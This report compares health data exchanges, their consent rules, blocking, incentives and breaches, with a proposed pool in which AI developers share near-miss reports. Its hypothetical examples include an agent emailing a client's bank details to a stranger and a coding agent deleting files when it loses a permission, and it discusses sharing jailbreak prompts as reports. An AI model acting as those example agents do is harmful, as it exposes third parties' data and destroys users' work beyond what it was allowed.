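The panel preferred digital credentials that prove an organisation's identity, who works there and in what role. These might have settled who made the requests in SelfRx's name, but they can't prove why somebody wants a record, and the central dispute in the lawsuit is about purpose.

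### Whose consent an AI incident report needs

A medical record usually describes one patient, who is the obvious person to ask for permission to share it, but an AI incident report can involve several people with different interests. Suppose an employee at an accounting firm asks developer A's agent to send out invoices, and the agent emails a client's bank details to a stranger.

Developer A consents by deciding to contribute the report. The accounting firm is A's customer, and its contract may limit what A can do with the firm's data, so A would need a clause that allows safety reports. The employee typed the instructions in the log. The firm could probably consent on the employee's behalf for work conversations, but somebody using a chatbot at home has no employer to do that. The client has no contract with A and may never have heard of it.

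EU data protection law can allow a company to use personal data without consent for a legitimate interest such as security, unless the person's own interests outweigh it. The law sets stricter conditions for using health information. Developers may therefore have a legal basis for sharing some reports without asking everyone mentioned in them, but they would still have to decide what to do when somebody objects.

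Opt-in would work especially badly for reports of misuse, because a developer would have to ask the person who wrote a jailbreak for permission to share the report. The pool would therefore lose the reports about attackers, whereas a health exchange that uses opt-in mostly loses the records of patients whom nobody asked. Opt-out has the same flaw, since attackers could simply opt out. Opt-out might suit business customers better, but if most banks and hospitals opted out, the pool would have few reports from places where failures can do the most harm.

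A workable rule would probably depend on the content of the report:

- Developers could share a plain description of the fault without asking anyone, provided it contains no names, quotations or recognisable details.
- They could share an attacker's prompt without the attacker's consent, after removing any personal information about other people.
- They would need permission from an innocent user to share a conversation that might identify her.
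- They would leave out the outside victim's identity, which other developers hardly ever need in order to fix the fault.

In the accounting case, the other developers need to know that the agent chose the wrong recipient and that no check stopped it, but they don't need the invoice. If nobody can reproduce the fault without the original log, A could ask the firm and the client to allow its use for that one case.

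### What the Frontier Model Forum allows

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use one another's information for nine purposes. Five, as the Forum describes them, concern defence: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in their own systems, strengthening safeguards, and preparing for incidents. The other four are safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies, and safety-specific model development.

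TEFCA's purposes apply when somebody requests a record, whereas the Forum's apply to everything a member does with the information afterwards. The Forum's approach covers more of what contributors worry about but is harder to check, and its brief doesn't explain how anyone would verify that members keep to the listed purposes.

Safety work also overlaps with ordinary product work. The Forum allows members to create artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. If B reports that its coding agent deletes files when it loses a permission, A can train its own agent to stop and ask instead. That makes A's agent safer, and it also helps A compete with B. The agreement seems to allow this, and it should, because a fix protects users only if developers can put it into their products.

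The bigger worry is that A will learn from B's report how B trained the agent, and copy the method to make its own models more capable. An engineer at A who has read the report can use the method without copying any text. A log would show that she opened the report, which she was allowed to do, but not whether she used the method.

Nor would A's later products prove much. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that A misuses the report. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that a similar method appears in its next model. If it doesn't, the chance is still 30 percent, because A's researchers may think of the same thing themselves. When B sees the method in A's model, the probability that A misused the report rises to

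(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18 percent.

B would be suspicious, but it would be wrong to accuse A, since the innocent explanation is still more than four times as likely.

The members would do better to limit what people read. Each could name a few safety engineers who may open full reports, and bar those engineers from work on new capabilities for some months. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams" to study each other's confidential data. At a small developer, though, the same people may work on both safety and capabilities. The pool's staff could also separate the fault and its fix from the details of how B built the agent, and show those details only to members who explain why they need them.

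Health networks have found it hard to verify who is requesting data. The Forum's members know one another, so vetting is easy for them, and almost the only difficulty is checking what the data will be used for. Vetting could become harder as the Forum carries out its plan to include other frontier AI companies. SAFE would need some of TEFCA's checks on ownership and past exclusions, because the alliance behind it is far larger. Otherwise, an attacker could set up a plausible AI company, join, and read about every member's weaknesses.

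### Different access for different readers

Competitors aren't the only people who could use the reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a sharing scheme with a vague mandate can bury some readers in useless detail while failing to reach those who need to know. The invented developers, A to F, could avoid this by giving each group a different view:

| Group | What it would see | Main condition |
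|---|---|---|
| Members' named safety staff | Descriptions of faults, attack prompts and fixes, without the contributor's name | Safety uses only |
| Outside evaluators | Full test conditions and selected logs | One approved project at a time, and no work for a competitor on the same subject |
| Governments | Serious incidents, with the developer's name | Limits on which agencies may use them, and for what |
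| The public | Totals, types of fault, and accounts of incidents after repairs | No working attack prompts |

Independent model evaluators would often see more than members do, because they don't sell a competing model. They could get access one project at a time, like the researchers who used New Hampshire's insurance database. But evaluators often depend on developers for money and access to models, so the pool should choose them, not the contributing developer.

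Deciding what governments may see is hardest, because some agencies test models and others impose fines. The developers could give a testing agency full reports on condition that it doesn't pass them to an enforcement agency, but only a law could make that promise reliable. They could also send governments the same anonymous descriptions that members see, and name a developer only when an incident is serious enough that the developer must report it anyway.

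The public would see the least detail, but enough to check whether the pool was doing anything. If the pool published how many reports led to a fix each year, people could judge it better than they can judge the Forum's agreement today.

These four groups leave out the accounting firm's client. TEFCA lists patients' access to their own records as a separate purpose, and under a revised procedure from August, providers can still verify such requests before answering, according to AHA's *Updated TEFCA Recognized Coordinating Entity procedures retains provider verification*. An AI pool could likewise let people harmed in an incident see the facts of their own case once they had shown that they were involved. The client would learn which of her details the agent had sent and to whom, but would not see A's analysis of the cause or any other developer's reports.

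## Why rivals contribute or hold back, and who pays

A hospital that shares a patient's records makes it easier for her to go elsewhere next time. Hospitals in Charleston, South Carolina, designed their exchange with this risk in mind. The Carolina eHealth Alliance, set up in 2011, covered only emergency departments and stored no data permanently. When a patient registered, the system assembled a temporary record from several hospitals. The doctor had four hours to read it and couldn't save it in her own hospital's files. Miller and Tucker (2014), in *Health information exchange, system size and information silos*, quote the founder as saying that the hospitals didn't want anyone mining the data or luring patients away.

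### Larger hospital groups share less with outsiders

Miller and Tucker tested whether such fears affect hospitals more widely, using a national survey, mostly from 2007, that asked 4,060 hospitals whether they exchanged patient data electronically. Among hospitals that belonged to a group, 68 percent exchanged data within it. Only 17 percent of all hospitals exchanged data with hospitals outside their group.

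For each additional hospital a group had in the local area, its members were about 2 percentage points more likely to share inside the group and 0.7 points less likely to share outside it. Three additional hospitals would cut outside sharing by 2.1 points, about an eighth of the average rate. These estimates adjust for the hospitals' size, state, finances and software.

The groups might have formed because their members already wanted to share data with one another. To account for this, Miller and Tucker also predicted each group's size from its size in 1994, before hospitals were planning for electronic exchange. The estimated fall in outside sharing then grew to about 4 points per additional hospital, but was much less precise.

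Large groups may simply gain less from outside records because they already hold most of what their patients need. To look for a commercial motive, Miller and Tucker compared hospitals that had more to lose from sharing with hospitals that had less:

| Type of hospital | Change in outside sharing per additional hospital in the group |
|---|---|
| Accepts insurance that lets patients switch hospitals freely | −0.7 points |
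| Doesn't accept it | −0.5 points |
| Above-average staff pay | −1.3 points |
| Below-average staff pay | −0.4 points |
| Has a specialty, such as cancer care | −1.1 points |
| Has no such specialty | −0.5 points |

All three comparisons fit the idea that hospitals protect valuable patients and expensive work. But the difference in the insurance comparison, which most directly tests the fear of losing patients, could be due to chance. Miller and Tucker call the evidence on motive only suggestive. They are more confident in rejecting a technical explanation, because larger groups were no less likely to exchange data with insurers, which don't compete for patients.

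The study shows that large groups hold back, but the number of competing hospitals nearby made little difference to how much hospitals shared.

Vest and Simon (2018), in *Hospitals' adoption of intra-system information exchange*, also found that hospitals with more exchange inside their group had less with outsiders. This doesn't settle the motive, since a hospital with a small computing staff might have less outside exchange just because it connected its own group first.

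Hospitals' fear of losing patients may have some basis. *Sharing information electronically with other hospitals is associated with increased sharing* (2020) followed pairs of hospitals from 2010 to 2016 and found that they had more patients in common after joining exchanges. Comparing each pair with itself over time controls for fixed differences between pairs, such as the distance between the two hospitals. But a shared patient may be one that a hospital lost or one that it gained.

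Some hospital groups share willingly when it helps their own patients. ONC, the federal health technology office, published interviews with officials at six hospital groups, chosen from those with relatively high rates of information exchange with outside providers. All six had made exchange a priority, and they favoured exchange with providers who were already caring for their patients.

Organisers of new networks often recruit one large, famous member to attract the rest, but Miller and Tucker warn that this member may join and then share very little. They recommend obliging it to share, by contract or through the technology. They also found that hospitals were more likely to share with outsiders when other hospitals nearby did, so a large member that withholds data can discourage the others from sharing.

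### Who blocks whom

Exchanges deal with many hospitals and software companies, so they can often tell who is holding back. Jordan Everson, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues surveyed exchanges nationally in 2019, and 89 of the 106 eligible replied. ONC reports that 55 percent said companies that sell record software obstructed sharing at least sometimes, through unreasonable prices, restrictive contracts, artificial barriers or refusals. Thirty percent said this of hospital groups.

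Hospitals gave a different answer. TechTarget describes a 2021 federal survey of 2,092 hospitals, in which they blamed other healthcare providers more often than software companies. In later surveys they accused providers much less often, according to ONC:

| Whom hospitals suspected of blocking | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 36% | 12% | 9% |
| State, regional or local exchanges | 19% | 20% | 15% |
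| Companies that make certified record software | 17% | 22% | 12% |
| National networks | 7% | 6% | 4% |

Hospitals and exchanges probably disagree partly because they deal with different organizations. An exchange negotiates connections with software companies, while a hospital notices when a nearby clinic doesn't respond. Many exchanges also compete with the software companies' own networks, so they may be quicker to see a high price as an obstruction. ONC's *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations’ Experiences* cautions that these surveys measure perceptions, and that whether a practice is unlawful depends on the facts of each case.

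Exchanges also report less blocking than before. According to Healthcare Dive, 71 percent had experienced possible blocking in 2025, down from more than 90 percent in 2019. But about a third of those that had experienced it from a software company still called it routine, the same share as in 2019. This suggests that a small group of persistent offenders causes much of the remaining blocking.

### A ban with few penalties so far

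Congress banned information blocking in 2016, and the detailed rules took effect in April 2021. The rules have limited exceptions, for example to protect privacy or security (HHS-OIG, 2025). Other exceptions cover reasonable fees for access and requests that an organisation can't feasibly meet. A hospital can therefore have a lawful reason to refuse a suspicious request, but it may have to prove that its refusal met the exception's conditions.

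The penalties depend on who does the blocking. Software companies, networks and exchanges face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to HIT Consultant. Hospitals and doctors can lose Medicare payments instead. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) dates the fines to September 2023 and the Medicare penalties to mid-2024. Providers outside the relevant Medicare programmes faced no penalty when Compliance Today (2026) examined the rules in March.

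Enforcement has been slow. The government received more than 1,700 complaints of possible blocking after opening a portal for them in 2021, according to The Sequoia Project's *Industry Readiness for Information Blocking Enforcement*. In February 2026, ONC announced that it had begun sending notices to software companies. Healthcare Dive called this the first potential enforcement action in nearly a decade. A notice can lead to a corrective plan, the loss of a product's federal certification, or a referral to the inspector general, but it isn't itself a penalty. In March, the head of ONC told senators that the government hadn't yet penalised anyone.

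The rules are also unsettled. In December 2025, the health department proposed tightening the exceptions, according to McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*. It issued the final rule in October 2026 but put off those changes, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*.

A large fine deters little if companies don't expect to pay it. If a software company earns $200,000 by blocking a connection, a $1 million fine makes blocking unprofitable only if the chance of paying exceeds 20 percent. Yet reports of blocking in surveys fell before the government had fined anyone. ONC's *Updated Insights on Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* suggests that providers changed their practices in response to the rules, and that software companies may have done so earlier,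 in anticipation of them. If so, a clear legal duty can change behaviour even when enforcement is weak. However, the surveys can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of better technology or a change in how people answer.

A similar ban would be harder to apply to AI developers because they can easily keep near misses quiet. It could stop a developer from withholding a report that others know about, but it would do little if the developer never wrote a report.

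### Who pays for an exchange

American health information exchanges developed with public funding. *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability* says the country has invested more than $36 billion since 2009 in electronic records and the networks that connect them. Much of this money rewarded hospitals and doctors for using record software. Miller and Tucker note that, for a time, a hospital could meet the data exchange requirement with a single test using a fictional patient. The government was paying for the ability to share data, which large hospital groups could acquire without sharing any with their rivals.

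A lasting source of income was harder to find. *Barriers Over Time to Full Implementation of Health Information Exchange* (Kruse, Regier and Rheinboldt, 2014) reviewed research up to early 2014 and concluded that viable business plans for exchanges were rare. Some federal incentive programmes ended in 2021. Chang, Everson and colleagues counted 90 operating exchanges eligible for the national survey in 2023, down from 106 in 2019.

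Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026) reports that David Kendrick, an adviser to the exchanges' trade association, attributes this 15 percent fall mainly to consolidation. When two exchanges merge, the count falls even if every hospital stays connected, so a drop of 16 doesn't mean that 16 exchanges failed. Kendrick would prefer to measure the share of Americans whom exchanges serve. That would be a better measure, but it might not show when a merged exchange offers its members less.

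About 35 percent of the 77 exchanges that answered the 2025 survey said that income from participants covered all their operating costs. The rest needed other sources, such as grants or Medicaid money, and even after more than 15 years of federal support, they would have to cut costs or raise fees if that money stopped. Kendrick nonetheless regards the 35 percent as a sign of strength, since those exchanges need no subsidy.

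The most common service these exchanges offer is an alert, for example when a patient goes into hospital. Alerts are easier to sell than database access because doctors can see immediately what they are getting. About three-quarters of the exchanges also supply data for analysing the performance of providers or networks. Competing AI developers would probably refuse to fund similar analysis of their own performance, but they might pay for a warning that an attack on another company's model was likely to work on theirs.

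Money would probably be a smaller obstacle for the six AI developers than for hospitals. If their pool cost $3 million a year, split equally, each would pay $500,000, roughly the cost of one or two senior engineers. A small start-up would find this harder to afford. The pool could base its fees on revenue, though this might give the largest members more influence.

### Savings that go to somebody else

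Even a useful exchange can struggle to collect fees if the organisations that pay aren't the ones that benefit. Suppose a hospital charges $600 for a scan that costs it $200. A shared record shows that the patient had the same scan last week, so the hospital doesn't repeat it. If her insurer pays for each scan, the insurer saves $600 and the hospital loses $400 of profit. If the insurer pays a fixed amount for the whole visit, the hospital saves $200.

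Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with a higher share of Medicare patients were slightly more likely to share information with outsiders. They suggest, very speculatively, that fixed payments could be the reason. In a case study they cite, information exchange in Memphis emergency departments was associated with significantly less use of services and lower costs. We can't tell from one city how much a typical hospital would save, and savings for the health system may reduce the hospital's income.

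*Health Information Exchange in US Hospitals* (Holmgren and Adler-Milstein, 2017) reviewed progress seven years into the federal programme. It still described fast access to connected records as a potential benefit and found the country far from a national system. Low use makes the benefits hard to measure, and without strong evidence of them, hospitals have little reason to pay. Newer networks may have the same problem. Of the 16 exchanges in the 2025 survey that had joined TEFCA, the national framework, 56 percent said only a few of their members were taking part in it through them.

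### Why a developer would keep its report

The same mismatch between who pays and who benefits can stop an AI developer from contributing a report. Suppose a near-miss report from developer A is worth 3 units to each of A's five rivals, because they can fix the fault before it harms anyone. Preparing the report is worth 1 unit to A, whose engineers learn from it, but costs A 2 units, including staff time, legal review and the risk of a lawsuit.

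The six developers together gain 5 × 3 + 1 − 2 = 14. But A alone gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it withholds the report.

The pool could change this by letting only contributors read it. If the other five each supply one such report, those reports are worth 15 to A. A then gets 15 + 1 − 2 = 14 if it contributes and nothing if it stays out. In a pool open to everyone, A could get 15 without contributing, which is why an open pool tends to lose contributors.

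The contributors-only rule doesn't solve the problem of getting started. If nobody else contributes, A still loses 1. If just one other developer contributes, A gains 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Each developer may therefore be willing to join but not to go first. They could avoid this by agreeing to submit their first reports on the same day and to have the pool's staff release them only once all six have arrived.

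The rivals that read a report could also pay its contributor. If each of the five rivals paid A 0.3, A would gain 0.5 overall and each rival would keep 2.7. But paying for every report would encourage developers to send in trivial ones.

#### Empty and late reports

So far, every contribution in the example has been a good report, but a developer could meet the rule with a page of vague remarks. Suppose an empty report costs 0.2 to write and is worth nothing to anyone. A could also send a good report six months late, when the legal risk has faded and the cost has fallen to 0.5, but the report is then worth only 1 to each rival.

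| What A does | A's gain if the other five send good, prompt reports | Each developer's gain if all six do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a good, prompt report | 14 | 14 |
| Sends an empty report | 14.8 | −0.2 |
| Sends a good report late | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |

Access rules alone aren't enough, because A does best by joining and contributing badly. But fairly light checks could stop the empty reports. If the staff deny a round of reports to anyone they catch, A's expected gain from cheating falls by 15 times the chance of being caught. A then does better by reporting honestly if that chance is above 0.8/15, or about 5 percent.

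Checks have to be stricter when the pool holds few good reports. If only one other developer sends good reports, A would lose just 3 by losing access, so the staff would have to catch about 27 percent of empty reports. Those stricter checks could annoy members when that would do the pool the most harm.

Late reports are harder to prevent. Developer A can say its engineers needed six months to understand the fault, and sometimes that will be true. The pool could ask for a short warning within days and the full analysis later, much as SAFE's draft separates the initial report from later updates.

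#### When helping a rival costs money

A report can also help the other developers win A's customers. Suppose A loses 20 percent of whatever its rivals gain from its report. They gain 15, so A loses 3, and contributing still leaves it with 11. If all six developers learn equally from one another, A would prefer to stay out only if it lost more than 93 percent of its rivals' gains.

The result changes if A is well ahead. Its rivals' reports may describe faults it fixed long ago and be worth only 0.5 each to A. Contributing would then gain A 2.5 + 1 − 2 = 1.5 before any lost business, so A would stay out if that loss exceeded 10 percent of what its rivals gained. Hospitals showed a similar pattern, in which the largest groups had the most records and shared less with outsiders. The other five developers could continue without A and still gain 4 × 3 + 1 − 2 = 11 each, but they would lose the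 reports from the company with the most advanced models.

These numbers are invented, and no developer could measure its own so precisely. They still suggest sharing near misses first and the scores of unreleased models later, because knowing how to stop an agent from deleting files probably wins a developer few customers.

Excluding companies that don't contribute can also harm the public. If an attack works on an excluded developer's model, that developer's users suffer for a decision they didn't make. The pool could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the rest for contributors. If one of the five reports were urgent, a developer that stayed out would get 3 instead of nothing, while a contributor would still get 14, so the incentive to join would remain strong.

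### Could sharing break competition law?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to stop rivals from cooperating at their customers' expense. The main American rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

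Felstead applies these rules to AI safety work. His analysis suggests roughly this division:

| What the developers do | Concern | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports or test each other's models | Usually little | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Share planned prices, release dates or customer data | Rivals can coordinate without a formal agreement | Risky, depending on the facts |
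| Agree on a minimum price for safer models | Price fixing | Unlawful, even if the money pays for safety |
| Agree that one will serve businesses and another consumers | Dividing the market | Unlawful |
| Agree to stop development when a member's model fails a safety test | Limiting output | A considerable risk of automatic condemnation |

Evaluation results can fall between the top two rows. Suppose A is about to cut its prices because it expects E to release a strong model next month. The pool then shows that E's model has failed its safety tests and needs months of work, so A keeps its prices high. The two companies never discussed prices, but A's customers pay more because of what E shared. The pool could reduce this risk by holding back results until the model's release and keeping them away from staff who set prices.

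An agreement to pause development carries more legal risk than sharing the test result that triggers it. Felstead sees little difficulty if a developer hears about a dangerous capability and decides on its own to stop, and none if a law requires it to stop. A contract between rivals to stop together is much riskier. The companies would have a better argument that a court should apply the rule of reason if each made its own agreement with the same independent auditor, rather than with its rivals, and the tests were objective. They could still lose, because one company's failed test would halt another's work.

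#### Four ways to reduce the uncertainty

Felstead proposes several changes to American law and policy:

- **Extend the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research contracts, and partners that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks it would probably cover joint safety tests. He would add a narrow exception for pauses, because the act doesn't protect limits on output.
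- **Copy the exemption for cybersecurity.** In 2015 Congress exempted companies that share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for risks from frontier models.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. New ones could include a safe harbour for AI safety research.
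- **Ask in advance.** Developers can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may say that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions.

An exemption from Congress would give the most certainty but be the hardest to get. Guidelines are quicker to issue, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, and a new administration can change them. A favourable letter from the Justice Department only describes what the department intends at the time.

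The old guidelines might not have helped much anyway. They presumed some collaborations lawful if the partners had no more than 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. Felstead doubts that leading AI developers could meet either test. A pool becomes more useful as more major developers join, but both tests also become harder to meet.

Antitrust authorities have accepted sharing between competitors in other fields. In 2014, the two American agencies issued a statement reassuring companies about sharing cybersecurity information. A 2023 European Union regulation states that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. A pool of near-miss reports fits that reasoning well, since each developer has seen failures that the others haven't. Neither document guarantees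 that a particular AI pool would be lawful.

#### Is the fear overstated?

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Investigations are expensive, and agencies don't open one merely because competitors are working together. He argues that the uncertainty still does harm, because a company may avoid a lawful project if the possible legal costs seem larger than its share of the benefit. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination they would allow.

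The developers' conduct suggests that fear of antitrust law isn't decisive. Six of them share information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Progress Update* says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. But the Forum's agreement is narrow, and lawyers' caution may be one reason. A company that doesn't want to share for commercial reasons could also use competition law as an excuse. Asking the Justice Department about a specific plan would help show which reason matters more, since a company that still refused to share after a favourable answer would need another explanation.

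The contributors-only rule could itself create a competition problem. If the six largest developers ran the pool and refused to admit a smaller rival, the rival could argue that they were withholding information it needed to sell a safe product. Published entry conditions that a small company could realistically meet would weaken this complaint. For example, a developer with no near misses to report could contribute by running agreed tests or checking whether other members' fixes work.

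## Break-ins and outages at the hub and at the edges

Every copy of a report gives an attacker another place to find it. If developers A to F pool their near misses, they have to plan for four failures: theft of the stored data, theft of an index or system logins, alteration of the data, and loss of service. How far each failure spreads depends on the system's design.

| Failure | Central repository | Federated query | Hybrid |
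|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of stored data | One break-in can expose everyone's reports | One break-in exposes one member's reports, plus any it has fetched | As in federated query, plus whatever the centre stores |
| Theft of an index or logins | An administrator's login may open everything | A member's login lets the thief query all the others | As in federated query, and the index shows who holds what |
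| Alteration | One false entry can mislead every reader | A false entry misleads those who fetch it | A changed index entry can also hide a genuine report |
| Loss of service | All searches stop | One member's reports go missing, unless a shared login system fails | Members can't look up who holds a report, but can still ask one another |

Distributed analysis limits theft much as a federated query does, but an attacker who took over the centre could try to send every participant a harmful program.

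### Change Healthcare

The largest American health data breach so far, at Change Healthcare, combined theft with loss of service. Change is a hub but not a health information exchange. It is a clearinghouse, a company that carries bills, payments and insurance checks between care providers and insurers. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* puts its traffic at 15 billion transactions a year.

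On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter a portal for remote access to Change's computers. Andrew Witty, who ran Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the portal didn't ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The intruders moved to other systems and copied data. Nine days after the break-in, they launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't open them.

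Change cut off its data centres before it knew how the attackers had got in. Witty said this kept the attack from spreading to other organisations, but admitted the shutdown was very disruptive. He paid a ransom, but the company still had to rebuild its technology from scratch.

Nearly all pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March. Most of the network was back after two months, but the clearinghouse took about nine, according to TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack* (2024). Medical claims nationwide had recovered much sooner, partly because providers found other ways to send them.

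But when the hospital association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 67 percent said it was difficult or very difficult to change clearinghouses, as Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack* reports. The attack had affected patient care at 74 percent of the hospitals, for example by delaying insurers' approval of treatment. A third said it had disrupted more than half their revenue. The hospitals' own computers were mostly working, but they couldn't get paid. UnitedHealth eventually lent providers $8.5 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse*, and the federal government advanced about $3.3 billion more, according to AAFP, the family doctors' association.

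It took well over a year to establish how many people the theft affected. Change's first report to regulators, in July 2024, gave a placeholder figure of 500. Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025) reports that the estimate rose to 100 million, then 190 million, and finally 192.7 million in July 2025. Witty blamed part of the delay on damage to the stolen files, which made it harder to see whose details they contained.

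Meanwhile, hospitals still had to warn affected patients but didn't know who they were. According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, regulators wouldn't start the hospitals' 60-day deadline until Change had given the hospitals the information they needed. After a theft from an AI pool, A would need to know within hours which of its attack prompts the thief had. The pool could avoid much of this kind of uncertainty by keeping an inventory of its reports on a separate system.

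### SingHealth

SingHealth is a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore. A separate company, IHiS, ran its patient database, which was a central store for one organisation, not an exchange between competitors.

The public inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | The attacker infects staff computers, probably through deceptive emails |
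| December 2017 to June 2018 | The attacker spreads through the network and takes over administrators' accounts |
| 11 June 2018 | IHiS staff notice unauthorised logins and failed attempts to open the database |
| 26 June | The attacker obtains a working database login |
| 27 June to 4 July | The attacker copies records until an administrator notices the queries and helps stop them |
| 9 July | IHiS's senior managers hear about it |
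| 20 July | The public hears about it |

The attacker took the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients and the medication records of about 159,000, and searched repeatedly for the Prime Minister's records. The inquiry attributed the attack to an "advanced persistent threat", and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) describes such groups as typically linked to states. The government said it knew who was responsible but wouldn't name them.

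The inquiry nevertheless concluded that the theft wasn't inevitable. The attacker reached the database through a network connection that didn't need to exist. Administrators were supposed to use a second proof of identity, but other ways of logging in didn't require one. A security test in early 2017 had found several weaknesses, and IHiS hadn't properly fixed them.

Staff also had 16 days between the first warning signs and the first theft. The manager responsible for reporting incidents held back because he thought his team would come under more pressure once senior managers knew. The failed logins were near misses that stayed inside the company, and AI developers' near misses might go unshared for a similar reason.

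SingHealth owned the system but lacked the expertise to judge whether IHiS was protecting it. The privacy regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000. If six developers hired an operator for their pool, they would need someone of their own who could check the pool's security.

A federated design might not have made the SingHealth theft any smaller. In a national federated exchange, SingHealth would have been one of the edges and would still have held the records of all 1.5 million patients.

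### A borrowed login in New England

The New England Healthcare Exchange Network, which has more than 50 member organisations, had a confirmed breach. A vendor's employee got in with the login of a worker at Codman Square Health Center, a member clinic in Boston. The HIPAA Journal's *PHI Improperly Accessed via New England Healthcare Exchange Network* reports that the employee opened information on 3,840 people, only 140 of whom were the clinic's own patients. The other 96 percent had no reason to expect that a clinic they didn't use could expose their details.

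The clinic learned of the breach in July 2016 but couldn't say when it had happened. FierceHealthcare's *HIE breach raises new, unanticipated questions* (2016) points out that the clinic also lacked contact details for most of the people affected, so some may never have found out.

A stolen login can work wherever the records are stored, as long as the design lets members see one another's records. Exchanges therefore depend on members to report stolen logins quickly. HealtheConnections, an exchange in New York State, requires its members to report even suspected breaches. eHealth Exchange's *Adverse Security Event Notification* (2020), a draft policy for a national network, has members warn both the coordinating committee and certain other members. An AI developer might hesitate to tell five competitors that it had been hacked, so the six could agree to send the first warning only to the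 pool's staff, who would cancel the login.

### Where thieves find health records

Federal breach data have no separate category for exchanges, so they can't show whether exchanges are safer than hospitals, but they do show where the largest breaches happen. According to Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024*, 663 large breaches affected about 242.9 million people that year, and the Change attack accounted for 79 percent of those people. The other 662 breaches affected an average of about 76,000 people each. Datapath, summarising the same federal report, says the breached data were most often on network servers, and that breaches involving hospitals' contractors affected the most people.

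One year with a huge breach could be misleading, but the longer record is similar. Scott Gee, a security adviser at the American Hospital Association, says in its *Top 3 Healthcare Cyber Threats in 2026* that hospitals and health systems accounted for about 12 percent of the records stolen between 2020 and 2025. Leaving out the Change breach would raise that to only about 16 percent. The association has an interest in showing that other companies lose more data than its members do, although it takes the figures from federal reports.

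These figures count stolen records, so they partly reflect where the most copies are. A contractor that serves 500 hospitals will lose more records than one hospital does, even if its security is better. But contractors have also become involved in a larger share of breaches, up from an average of 20 percent between 2009 and 2017 to 43 percent in the first half of 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*).

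The American Hospital Association has calculated that thieves took more than 90 percent of hacked health records from outside the main record system. The developers could likewise guard the pool carefully and still have its reports stolen from the emails, chat channels and bug trackers where engineers paste them.

### Six stores or seven

In *Reimagining Health Data Exchange*, Balsari, Fortenko and colleagues (2018) argued for a federated design over a central repository of health records for India's 1.3 billion people, partly because a central repository would create a single point of failure. Keeping a central copy of the six developers' 600 reports would also add risk.

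This example assumes that every store has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and that a breach exposes everything in the store. If each of the six developers keeps its own 100 reports, breaches expose an average of 6 × 0.02 × 100 = 12 reports a year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4 percent.

A central repository adds a seventh store. The developers keep their originals, so the expected loss of 12 reports a year remains, and the central copy adds another 0.02 × 600 = 12. The central copy also creates a 2 percent chance each year of losing all 600 reports at once. Without it, losing all 600 would take six separate breaches in the same year, which has a probability of 0.02⁶, or about one in 16 billion.

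That last figure is far too optimistic, because it depends on the six breaches being independent. If a quarter of each developer's risk comes from a flaw in software that all six use, there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that one attack opens every store. The average loss is still 12, but the chance of losing all 600 rises to about one in 200.

| Arrangement | Average copies stolen per year | Chance of any theft | Chance of losing all 600 |
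|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent stores | 12 | 11.4% | About 1 in 16 billion |
| Six stores with some shared software | 12 | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| Six independent stores and a central copy | 24 | 13.2% | 2% |
| The same, but every member downloads the whole pool | 84 | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The last row is the worst because it puts all 600 reports in each of seven places. A federated system is nearly as exposed if members save everything they fetch. Stolen logins can have a similar effect even if members save nothing. If each member has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a login that can query all the others, the yearly chance that a thief can reach the whole pool is 11.4 percent.

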